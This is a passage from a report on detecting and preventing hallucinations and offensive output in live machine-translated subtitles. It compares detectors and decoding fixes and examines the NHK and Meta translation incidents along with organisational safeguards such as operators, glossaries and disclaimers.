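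For well-resourced languages, the probability check, which needs almost no extra computation, came within three points of the best detector. The attention detector, which had done well in earlier German–English tests, was close to useless. For poorly resourced languages, where hallucinations are most frequent, LaBSE lost 23 points, probably because it was trained on too little text in Kashmiri or Manipuri. BLASER-QE held up best. In translation between Spanish and Yoruba, for which the NLLB model had no direct training pairs, no detector averaged more than 66.

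The averages also obscure large differences between language directions. Source contribution scored 97 from English into German but 36 from English into Russian, which is worse than guessing. Each direction has fewer than 200 translations, and in some directions only about 3 percent contain a hallucination, so a few sentences can change a score substantially. The averages are more reliable, but they are all based on the output of one NLLB model.

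ALTI+ was better than the other methods at identifying which words were hallucinated, scoring 78 compared with 70 for both probability and OTTAWA. Removing a single invented word would require this kind of precision, although deleting a word can also make the sentence ungrammatical.

### Newer detectors

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) built a hallucination detector for translation from Sinhala, spoken in Sri Lanka, into English. Because labelled hallucinations are scarce, they made their own by damaging correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a model rewrite the sentence loosely. They then trained a multilingual network to mark the wrong words.

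A network trained this way might learn to recognise damaged English and ignore the Sinhala, so they tested it with the wrong source sentences. Its score fell from 97.0 to 54, close to guessing. It flagged 4.5 percent of the faithful translations when given the right source and all of them when given a wrong one, so it does use the source. But a second version, trained on the English alone, still reached 85, so the damage leaves traces that a real hallucination may lack.

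Dale and colleagues give another reason for caution about artificial examples, which is that a detector that does better on them may do worse on real errors. They made the NLLB model hallucinate more by weakening the connection between its encoder and decoder. Source contribution scored 83 on these artificial hallucinations and probability scored 72, but on natural hallucinations probability scored higher, at 79 to 74.

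Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran their detector on real translations of 1,485 sentences by each of eight systems. It flagged as few as 51 sentences for a small NLLB model and as many as 433 for an OPUS-MT model. For each system, 22 to 97 of the flagged sentences passed both the probability check and LaBSE. Some may be confident errors that the other two checks miss, and others are surely false alarms, since the detector tends to flag synonyms such as "said" for "stated". Nobody checked the flagged sentences by hand. The researchers set the threshold using test data in which half the translations were wrong, so, as they acknowledge, it raises too many alarms on ordinary output.

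Combining detectors helps if they fail on different sentences. Vasileva and Sim tried this on 955 translations from their company's development work, 239 of which contained additions. Their quality estimator found 54 percent of the 239, and nearly all its alarms were right. Their word-alignment check found 34 percent, and only a fifth of its alarms were right. Counting an alarm from either detector raised the share found to 75 percent, but only 36 percent of those alarms were right. On a much smaller set of translations that a language model had edited, the alignment check did far better than the quality estimator, finding 95 percent of the additions compared with 36 percent. An operator would need to test detectors on output from the system in use.

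### False alarms in an hour of subtitles

None of the ranking scores measures how many good subtitles a detector would remove. That number depends on the threshold and on how rare failures are, and even a small false-alarm rate matters when almost every sentence is good.

Suppose 600 sentences are spoken in an hour at an event and each is shown in 42 languages, for a total of 25,200 displayed sentences. If one in 10,000 is a serious failure, there will be about 2.5 failures. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of good sentences will suppress about 252 of them. The table is for a detector that catches 90 percent of failures. The rates are invented for illustration, except for the 4.5 percent, which is the Sinhala detector's false-alarm rate on clean test sentences.

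| Failure rate | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Good sentences suppressed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.3 | 252 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 2.3 | 1,134 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 227 | 249 | 48% |

In the first case, a reader who follows one language loses about six good subtitles an hour. Without the detector, they would see a failure about once in 17 hours. Whether the detector is worth using depends on the kind of failure. Six gaps an hour are a nuisance, but one obscene sentence may end up in the newspapers. Most hallucinations are only baffling, and the detector doesn't seem worth using for those.

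The last row is closer to the case of a low-resource language or very unfamiliar material. The same detector then removes about one good sentence for each failure it catches, which is much easier to accept. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would let more failures through.

### Translating the sentence again

After an alarm, the system can translate the sentence again instead of leaving a gap. A false alarm then causes a delay and perhaps a worse wording. MinTox bars the offending word and translates again when it finds a listed word in the translation and none in the source. Most outputs are clean, so this adds little time on average, but a flagged sentence takes roughly twice as long.

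Costa-jussà and colleagues report that, for translation from English text, MinTox cut the share of outputs with a listed word from 0.592 to 0.033 percent on ordinary sentences, averaged over many languages. On HolisticBias, the set of sentences about people, the share fell from 0.407 to 0.030 percent. BLEU on the ordinary sentences fell slightly, from 17.96 to 17.29. ReSeTOX, an earlier method that adjusts the model's attention while it translates, reduced the shares only to 0.585 and 0.232 percent and lowered BLEU more.

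Banning every word on the list, not just the word that appeared, removes more offensive words but takes more computation. In a preliminary test on speech translated from English into text, it lowered the rate from 0.176 to 0.080 percent, while BLEU fell by about one point. MinTox works less well when the system speaks its translation aloud. On ordinary sentences translated from English, the rate fell only from 0.356 to 0.268 percent, partly because the ban applies to an intermediate text and not to the steps that turn it into sound. The speech recogniser that produced transcripts for the measurement may also have introduced errors. *Seamless* found the same weakness with a later model.

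Barring an offensive word does not always remove the offence. In the English test sentence "I think swole women are the worst", the system translated "swole", slang for "muscular", into the Catalan for "crazy". When that word was barred, the system left out the adjective and wrote that women are the worst. The new sentence contains no word on the list, but it insults far more people.

### Penalising words that fit any source

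Source-contrastive decoding tries to prevent hallucinations while the model is writing. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, start from the idea that a detached sentence should be about as likely for an unrelated source as for the real one. At each step, the method computes the probability of the next piece twice, once with the real source x and once with a randomly chosen other sentence x′, and scores the piece by

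log [p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) − λ · p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x′)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and they used 0.7. Take the German announcement that the train arrives at nine, and suppose the model is about to start either "The train arrives at nine" or "All our rooms have a view of the sea". These probabilities are invented:

| First word | With the real source | With an unrelated source | Difference |
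|---|---|---|---|
| "All" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.09 |
| "The" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.18 |

Ordinary greedy search would choose "All". The penalty makes "The" the better choice, because its probability depends more on the source.

They tested this on M2M-100 and SMaLL100 in 57 translation directions, most of them with little training data. They also tried a second penalty for words that would be likely if the system were set to translate into the wrong language. They counted a translation as defective if it shared almost no character sequences with the human translation.

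| Method | M2M-100: defective | M2M-100: repetitive | SMaLL100: defective | SMaLL100: repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 7.3% | 9.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Source penalty | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Both penalties | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The second penalty matters because the first can push the model into the wrong language. M2M-100 wrongly produced English in 260 of 57,684 translations with neither penalty, 375 with the source penalty alone, and 88 with both.

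For French and German paired with English, though, the rate of defective translations was already 0.0 percent, and both penalties together lowered M2M-100's BLEU score from 37.2 to 36.1. The decoder also has to process at least two versions of every sentence, which might take too long for a live system. A sensible compromise would be to use the method only for languages with many failures, or only after a detector has flagged a translation.

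Sennrich and colleagues showed that the language penalty made Llama 2 answer in English less often when the prompt asked for German, but they did not test the source penalty on general-purpose language models.

### A second system, or a better-trained first one

A system can also send the flagged sentence to a different translation model. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested this with ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised for translation. On English news sentences, the model's hallucination rate, as measured by BLASER-QE, ranged from 0.01 percent into German to 0.46 percent into Chinese. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 87 percent of a set of flagged German translations and 97 percent of a set of flagged Chinese translations.

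Retranslating the flagged sentences with an NLLB model fixed an average of 96.5 percent of them. NLLB worked well as a fallback, even though it hallucinated almost 14 times as often as ALMA overall, because the two models seldom failed on the same sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues had earlier found fallback systems useful for M2M-100.

It worked even better to have ALMA generate 40 alternatives and keep the one LaBSE scored as most similar to the source. This fixed 99.6 percent of the hallucinations, though that is a lot of text to generate while a speaker waits for the subtitle. Both percentages may be slightly too high, because BLASER-QE both identified the hallucinations and scored the replacements.

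Tang and colleagues object that all such repairs add computation and delay, since a detector has to examine every translation. They instead used training to reduce hallucinations. They collected ALMA's own hallucinations, paired each with a repaired translation, and trained the model to make the repair more probable and the hallucination less probable. The average hallucination rate fell by 96 percent, from 0.127 to 0.005 percent. Quality on the COMET scale dropped from 81.8 to 80.8, but mixing in the model's earlier training examples brought it back to 81.6 without raising the hallucination rate. Hallucinations also fell by 89 percent for French, Italian and Spanish, which the new examples did not cover.

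This remedy seems the most attractive for live use because it adds no delay. However, it requires access to the model and a lot of translation beforehand, since the researchers had to translate 10 million English sentences into German to find 673 hallucinations. Cleaning the training data, which greatly reduced offensive output in Meta's experiments, is a similar remedy. A developer who filters the data and retrains the model can still add a detector for the remaining errors.

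### Faithful translations of misheard speech

In a cascade, all these methods take the recogniser's transcript as the source. If the transcript says "As for my girl, she is the floor of yours", a Czech sentence about a girl and a floor is a faithful translation. Its words depend on the source as they normally would, its meaning is close to the transcript's, and a language model comparing the two should find nothing missing or added. A second system would translate the same wrong words, and source-contrastive decoding would, if anything, make the output follow them more closely.

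The strange wording might lower the translation model's probability enough to raise an alarm, but this is unreliable because a misheard phrase can be ordinary English, such as "crap ideas" for "craft ideas". A similarity check could also flag a correct translation as a hallucination. If a language model guessed what the speaker had meant and wrote the Czech for "Mister, the floor is yours", the result would differ from the transcript.

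To catch such an error, a check needs information from outside the transcript, such as the sound or a list of the people in the room. The BLASER family can compare speech with text, so in principle it could compare the subtitle with the recording. But its speech encoder would receive the same music, echo and unfamiliar name as the recogniser, and might encode them wrongly too.

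## How errors reach an audience and what organisers can do

A person who heard the speaker and knows who is in the room has information that these automatic checks lack. That person can fix an error in a written draft in a minute, but in live subtitles the audience reads the error before the person can fix it.

The speaker is unlikely to notice a mistranslation. The Romanian students at the fair had their backs to the screen, and probably couldn't have read the Czech anyway. The people who rely on subtitles are the least able to compare them with the speech, so they have little reason to suspect that a strange remark is not the speaker's own. A photo of the subtitle can also circulate long after any correction.

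Readers may also act on a translation before anyone corrects it. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on a working interpreter's blog, retells a 2017 case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian building worker's Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours, reportedly without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the original. The interpreter has a professional interest in such stories, but Facebook apologised for the error.

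A working group of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2025) warns that unverified machine translations published on sites such as Wikipedia end up in the training data of newer translation tools and make those tools worse.

### NHK and the islands with two names

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, streams an English-language television channel on its website and app. From April 2020, it offered live subtitles in other languages. NHK created English subtitles from the channel's audio and used Google's service to translate them. By 2022, viewers could choose from nine languages, including Chinese, French and Ukrainian.

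At 4 p.m. on 10 February 2025, a news report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims. An NHK employee noticed that some of the Chinese subtitles called them the Diaoyu Islands. NHK ended the subtitle service the same day, according to *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Staff then checked the past week's subtitles and found similar cases from the previous four days.

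Diaoyu is the usual Chinese name for the islands, so the subtitle was correct by the ordinary standards of translation, but a Japanese public broadcaster can hardly use China's name for them without seeming to take a side. Spanish translators face the same choice with the Falkland Islands, which are normally *las Malvinas* in Spanish. The output was not a hallucination and contained nothing offensive in itself. The two phrases NHK found even supported Japan's position, since one placed the islands in Okinawa Prefecture and the other described them as under Japanese control.

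NHK had a particular reason to be sensitive, which probably helps explain why it ended a nine-language service over a few subtitles in one language. In August 2024, a Chinese newscaster on contract told listeners to its Chinese-language news that the islands were Chinese territory. The Japan Times (2024) reported that NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, apologised to the public. Jiji Press' *NHK Faces Administrative Guidance over Chinese Staffer's Remarks* reports that the communications ministry then issued formal guidance to the broadcaster.

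Inaba said that "unstable translations" made the service unsuitable for NHK, which now urgently had to develop its own system, as quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). By August 2026, NHK was building a language model from about 20 million sentences of broadcast material, according to State Media Monitor's *Japan Broadcasting Corporation (NHK)* (2026). It had also adopted AI principles and revised its internal guidelines, with less emphasis on avoiding risk and more on using AI safely. Its detailed rules on human checking are not fully public.

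### A condolence post that announced a death

In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote on Instagram in Kannada, the state's official language, that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's software translated the post into English, and the translation, which appeared on his own account, announced his death instead. *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*, a CNN report by Orie, quotes the beginning of the translation: "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B."

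Meta attributed the output to an error by its translation model, according to PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, but gave no further detail. After "actress B." the translation starts a new sentence with "Took darshan of" (*darshan* is a respectful viewing), which suggests that the software may have mistaken the full stop after the initial for the end of a sentence. Kannada normally puts the main verb last and a description such as "who passed away yesterday" before the noun. If the software did split the sentence there, the first fragment would have contained the chief minister's name and "passed away yesterday", but not the verb for what he did. This explanation is a guess that nobody outside Meta can check.

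Every element of the false statement came from the post, which reported a death and named Siddaramaiah. The error was therefore a mistranslation rather than a hallucination, but it was far more harmful than most hallucinations.

Chief minister Siddaramaiah's media adviser emailed Meta to ask it to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliable, arguing that many users may not realise they are reading a faulty automatic translation instead of the original. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. The next day, the translation no longer described the chief minister as dead, but it still wrongly stated that the actress "who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects".

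Meta published this translation automatically, and because it wasn't subtitling live speech, it could have held the text back for an hour with little harm. But a social network publishes far too many posts for people to check every translation before it appears. As at a live event, the first person to read the text is therefore a member of the audience.

### Four kinds of unacceptable output

The two cases differ from each other and from the incidents at ELITR's tests. The table shows which safeguards could have caught each kind of output.

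| Kind of output | Example | What could catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive word | The word on the Czech screen at the student fair | A word list, or anyone who reads Czech | An operator who reads only English |
| Insult in ordinary words | "As for my girl, she is the floor of yours" | Someone who hears the speaker and reads the transcript | A word list, or a comparison of the transcript with its translation |
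| False statement | The chief minister's death | Someone who reads both languages, or perhaps a language model given both texts | A word list or a glossary |
| Politically unacceptable term | "Diaoyu Islands" on NHK | A glossary, or an editor who knows the broadcaster's policy | A comparison of meaning |

Whether a term is politically acceptable depends on the publisher's policy, which isn't stated in the source or the translation. A Chinese broadcaster would have objected to the Japanese name instead.

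The kinds can overlap. When Instagram added "terrorists" to a biography, the result was both a false statement and an insult in ordinary words.

The choice of language can also cause political trouble. Kocmi and colleagues warn that swapping Russian and Ukrainian might cause a serious political problem, and note that Montenegrins prefer a "Montenegrin" option in the language menu, even if its text is a copy of the Serbian.

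### Events and parliaments in 2025 and 2026

Many events now use machine translation. *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 205 people responsible for multilingual events at large companies in the US and UK. Of these, 88 percent already used AI interpretation, and 66 percent thought AI translation and captioning were better than human interpreters. The survey was published by Wordly, which sells AI interpretation. The respondents were organisers, not the audiences who relied on the translations, and few can have understood all the languages they were judging. Their answers are better evidence of how widely large companies use these systems than of how good the translations are.

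Other vendors describe similar uses. *AI Beyond the Research Lab* (Alicia, 2026), an account by the company EventCAT, reports that its system translated sessions at DH2026, a digital humanities conference with about 800 participants and up to 11 sessions running at once. It names a single professor as the person who introduced and operated the system. *Barotune Provides Live AI Multilingual Subtitles at DMTS 2026 Conference* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reads like publicity, reports that visitors to a media technology conference in November 2026 scanned a QR code to choose a subtitle language. Subtitles on phones avoid the shared screen behind the speaker, but organisers are less likely to notice errors in them.

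Parliaments have been more cautious. The European Parliament has a platform that transcribes and translates events live in all 24 official EU languages. *The Relevance, Usability and Acceptance of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Toader, 2026), a master's thesis from Vienna, includes an interview with Dragoș-Lucian Ciobanu, who heads the unit that runs it. He says its main purpose is access for people with disabilities, especially hearing impairments, and does not see it as a replacement for interpreters. Members also use it to follow a second meeting or to read a debate on their phones with the sound off. The Parliament uses a different tool for official transcripts of plenary speeches, and people revise the text before publication.

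Most debates in Luxembourg's parliament are in Luxembourgish, which only about half the population understands, according to a linguist quoted in Perera's *Mat Hëllef vu KI* (2026). The parliament is preparing live subtitles in Luxembourgish first, and translation may follow. This order makes sense technically, because staff can find and correct recognition errors before a translation model makes them worse. In August 2026, the Delhi Legislative Assembly invited a government agency to test live transcription and translation during its sittings. The Speaker said the assembly would review the output carefully, according to IANS's *Delhi Assembly begins trials of BHASHINI's AI powered live transcription* (2026).

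### Operators and delays

The most direct safeguard is an operator who reads each subtitle and blocks the bad ones. Kocmi and colleagues would ideally have an operator for each target language, because a translation model may produce an inappropriate word in only some languages. They add that so many operators would be hard to coordinate. ELITR would have needed 42, and a conference with 11 parallel sessions and ten languages would need 110.

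One person who understands the speaker can stop a recognition error in the transcript before it reaches any of the 42 translations, and would have caught the sentence about "my girl" for every audience. Only errors that arise in translation need a separate reader for each language. An organiser who can afford only one operator should therefore assign that person to the transcript, though this would not protect Czech readers from a rude word that only the Czech model produced.

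Operators also miss errors. When Kocmi and colleagues asked speakers of various languages to check translations, some were not careful enough to spot the errors and others hesitated to report them. At NHK, similar subtitles had appeared for days before the employee noticed one. Monitoring the subtitles may not have been that person's job, so the case doesn't show how well a trained operator would do. But at 600 sentences an hour, an operator has to judge one every six seconds, and almost all of them will be harmless.

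An operator can stop an error from reaching the audience only if the system delays the subtitle. Suppose the translation takes four seconds to settle, which is about the average lag of plain re-translation in the tests by Arivazhagan and colleagues. If the operator then needs three seconds to read it and one to react, the audience reads each sentence eight seconds late. A broadcaster can delay the picture and sound by the same amount, so viewers hardly notice. In a hall, the speaker may already be on the next slide, and deaf members of the audience would read a joke eight seconds after everyone else heard it.

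After its newscaster's remarks in 2024, NHK replaced live Chinese news on its international radio service with recordings, and planned to do the same in other languages. This much longer delay gives an editor time to listen to the whole bulletin, but it is no use for debates or audience questions.

### Glossaries

A glossary is a list of source terms with the translations that the system must use. It is the natural remedy for a case like NHK's because it can record a decision that the model could not have learned from either text. An entry for "Senkaku Islands" would have taken a minute to write, and the need for it was foreseeable after the events of 2024. However, a glossary can fix only the terms that somebody thinks to include, and NHK's president spoke of instability in general.

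The European Parliament's experience shows how much work this involves. Its committees include ENVI (environment) and PETI (petitions), which sound like "envy" and "petty". Ciobanu says his unit had to train the system on such acronyms and on personal names. In a cascade, the recogniser has to recognise them too, because a glossary entry for ENVI has no effect if the transcript contains "envy". The Parliament's translators were too busy to do much of this work, so the unit relied mainly on trainees. It had not yet adapted the system to Romanian in depth. A glossary of 100 terms for 42 languages would need 4,200 translations, each checked by someone who knows the language.

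A forced term can also be wrong in context. The NHK report was about China's reaction, and such reports often quote Chinese officials. If the software replaced the Chinese name for the islands with the Japanese one everywhere, it would misquote any official who had used the Chinese name. An editor would have to decide whether that was better or worse than the original problem. In languages like Czech, the system may also insert the right term with the wrong ending.

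### Disclaimers and prepared messages

Kocmi and colleagues suggest telling users that the translation may be wrong, that nobody has reviewed or authorised it, and that offensive words may appear by mistake. The European Parliament has a similar notice on the screen where users choose a language, stating that the text is automatically generated and is not an official transcript or an authentic record of the event. Human interpretation can carry such a notice too. Under the European Commission's *Interpretation Disclaimer*, only the speaker's own words count as original.

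These notices establish which version is official and give an offended person an explanation. It is less clear whether they change what people think when they read an insult. NHK's subtitles came with notices that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete. NHK still ended the service, but the reports do not describe how viewers reacted to the subtitles. The notice was also poorly suited to the error, because a Chinese reader who saw "Diaoyu Islands" had no reason to think that anything was missing.

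Toader cites a satisfaction score of 3.78 out of 5 from a 2023 pilot of the European Parliament's platform, which covered 45 hours of streaming and had 1,031 users. This suggests that people found the service useful despite its faults, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. Measuring that would require showing the same faulty subtitle to two groups, only one of which had seen the disclaimer, and asking both whom they blamed. If many readers don't know that a text is automatic, as the email from Siddaramaiah's office claims, there is reason to expect some effect, but the email was an injured party's complaint, not a measurement.

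The position of the notice also matters. A short label next to the subtitle, such as "automatic translation", will appear in a photo of it unless somebody crops the label out, whereas a warning on an opening screen will not.

More languages make all this harder, as Kocmi and colleagues point out. Many users understand only their own language, so professional translators have to prepare every message in advance, and nobody can change the wording at the last minute unless the organiser pays translators to be available. A general disclaimer is still manageable because an organiser can reuse it at every event. A specific message, such as "The last Czech subtitle was wrong, and the speaker said nothing of the kind", is much more useful but harder to provide, because it has to appear within seconds and in the right language. Six prepared messages in 42 languages already make 252 texts, and an organiser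 who needs a seventh can translate it quickly only with the same system that has just failed.

Prepared texts also help only if someone uses them. The blog post about the 2017 arrest describes a Pennsylvania police officer who used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his luggage and car, although there were professionally translated consent forms in the police car. The courts later threw out the evidence.

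### Human interpreters

Interpreters are less likely than machine translation to invent a sentence when a microphone is noisy or a name is unusual, because they hear the speaker directly and can see the room. They can ask for a repetition or tell the audience that they missed something. They also know, or can learn beforehand, what a client calls a disputed island. They remain the safer choice for a debate in which a wrong word could cause a diplomatic incident.

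People are not a complete safeguard, as an NHK newscaster showed when he made unscripted remarks about the Senkaku Islands on air. NHK then considered having artificial voices read the news. Within six months of his remarks, translation software had also caused trouble over the islands.

Machine translation errors may also reach an audience through a human interpreter who reads the output aloud. The Professional Interpreter's *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (2026) relays colleagues' accounts of two events at which people hired as interpreters read machine translations from their laptops. Other interpreters became suspicious because of the long delay and repeated mistakes with names and places. These are second-hand stories from an interested party, but an organiser can easily guard against the practice by asking how the interpreters work.

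Cost is the main reason organisers look for alternatives to human interpreters. In The Professional Interpreter's *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (2026), a client who had received an estimate for an event asked for a new one with AI replacing the interpreters. For languages that only a few participants need, the alternative to machine translation is often no translation at all. An organiser can use interpreters for the main languages and automatic subtitles for the rest, but then the least common languages, where models tend to make the most errors, get the least human attention.

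### Turning a language off

A switch that turns off one language at a time is easy to add, and it limits the damage from every kind of error by stopping the subtitles that follow the first bad one. At the student fair, it might even have prevented the incident, because the Czech output was already nonsense before the inappropriate word appeared, and an operator who noticed this could have turned Czech off.

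The switch that hides the displayed text has to be within reach of someone who can use it. ELITR's programs ran on computers in several countries, and when a fault occurred, the person in charge of the display sometimes had to contact several teams to find its source. Hiding the text doesn't require finding the fault. The organiser should also decide beforehand who may hide it and on what grounds, since a technician who has to ask for permission during a speech will probably be too late.

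NHK turned off all nine languages because of errors reported in one. Siddaramaiah's office asked Meta to suspend only translation from Kannada, which would have left other users unaffected. The narrower measure is enough when only one language is being mistranslated. If the speech recogniser is failing, every translation is affected, and the organiser should stop them all.

When an operator turns a language off, people who depend on its subtitles lose access to the event. A deaf participant may still be able to use the transcript in the speaker's language, so the display should let the operator stop the translations and leave the transcript running.
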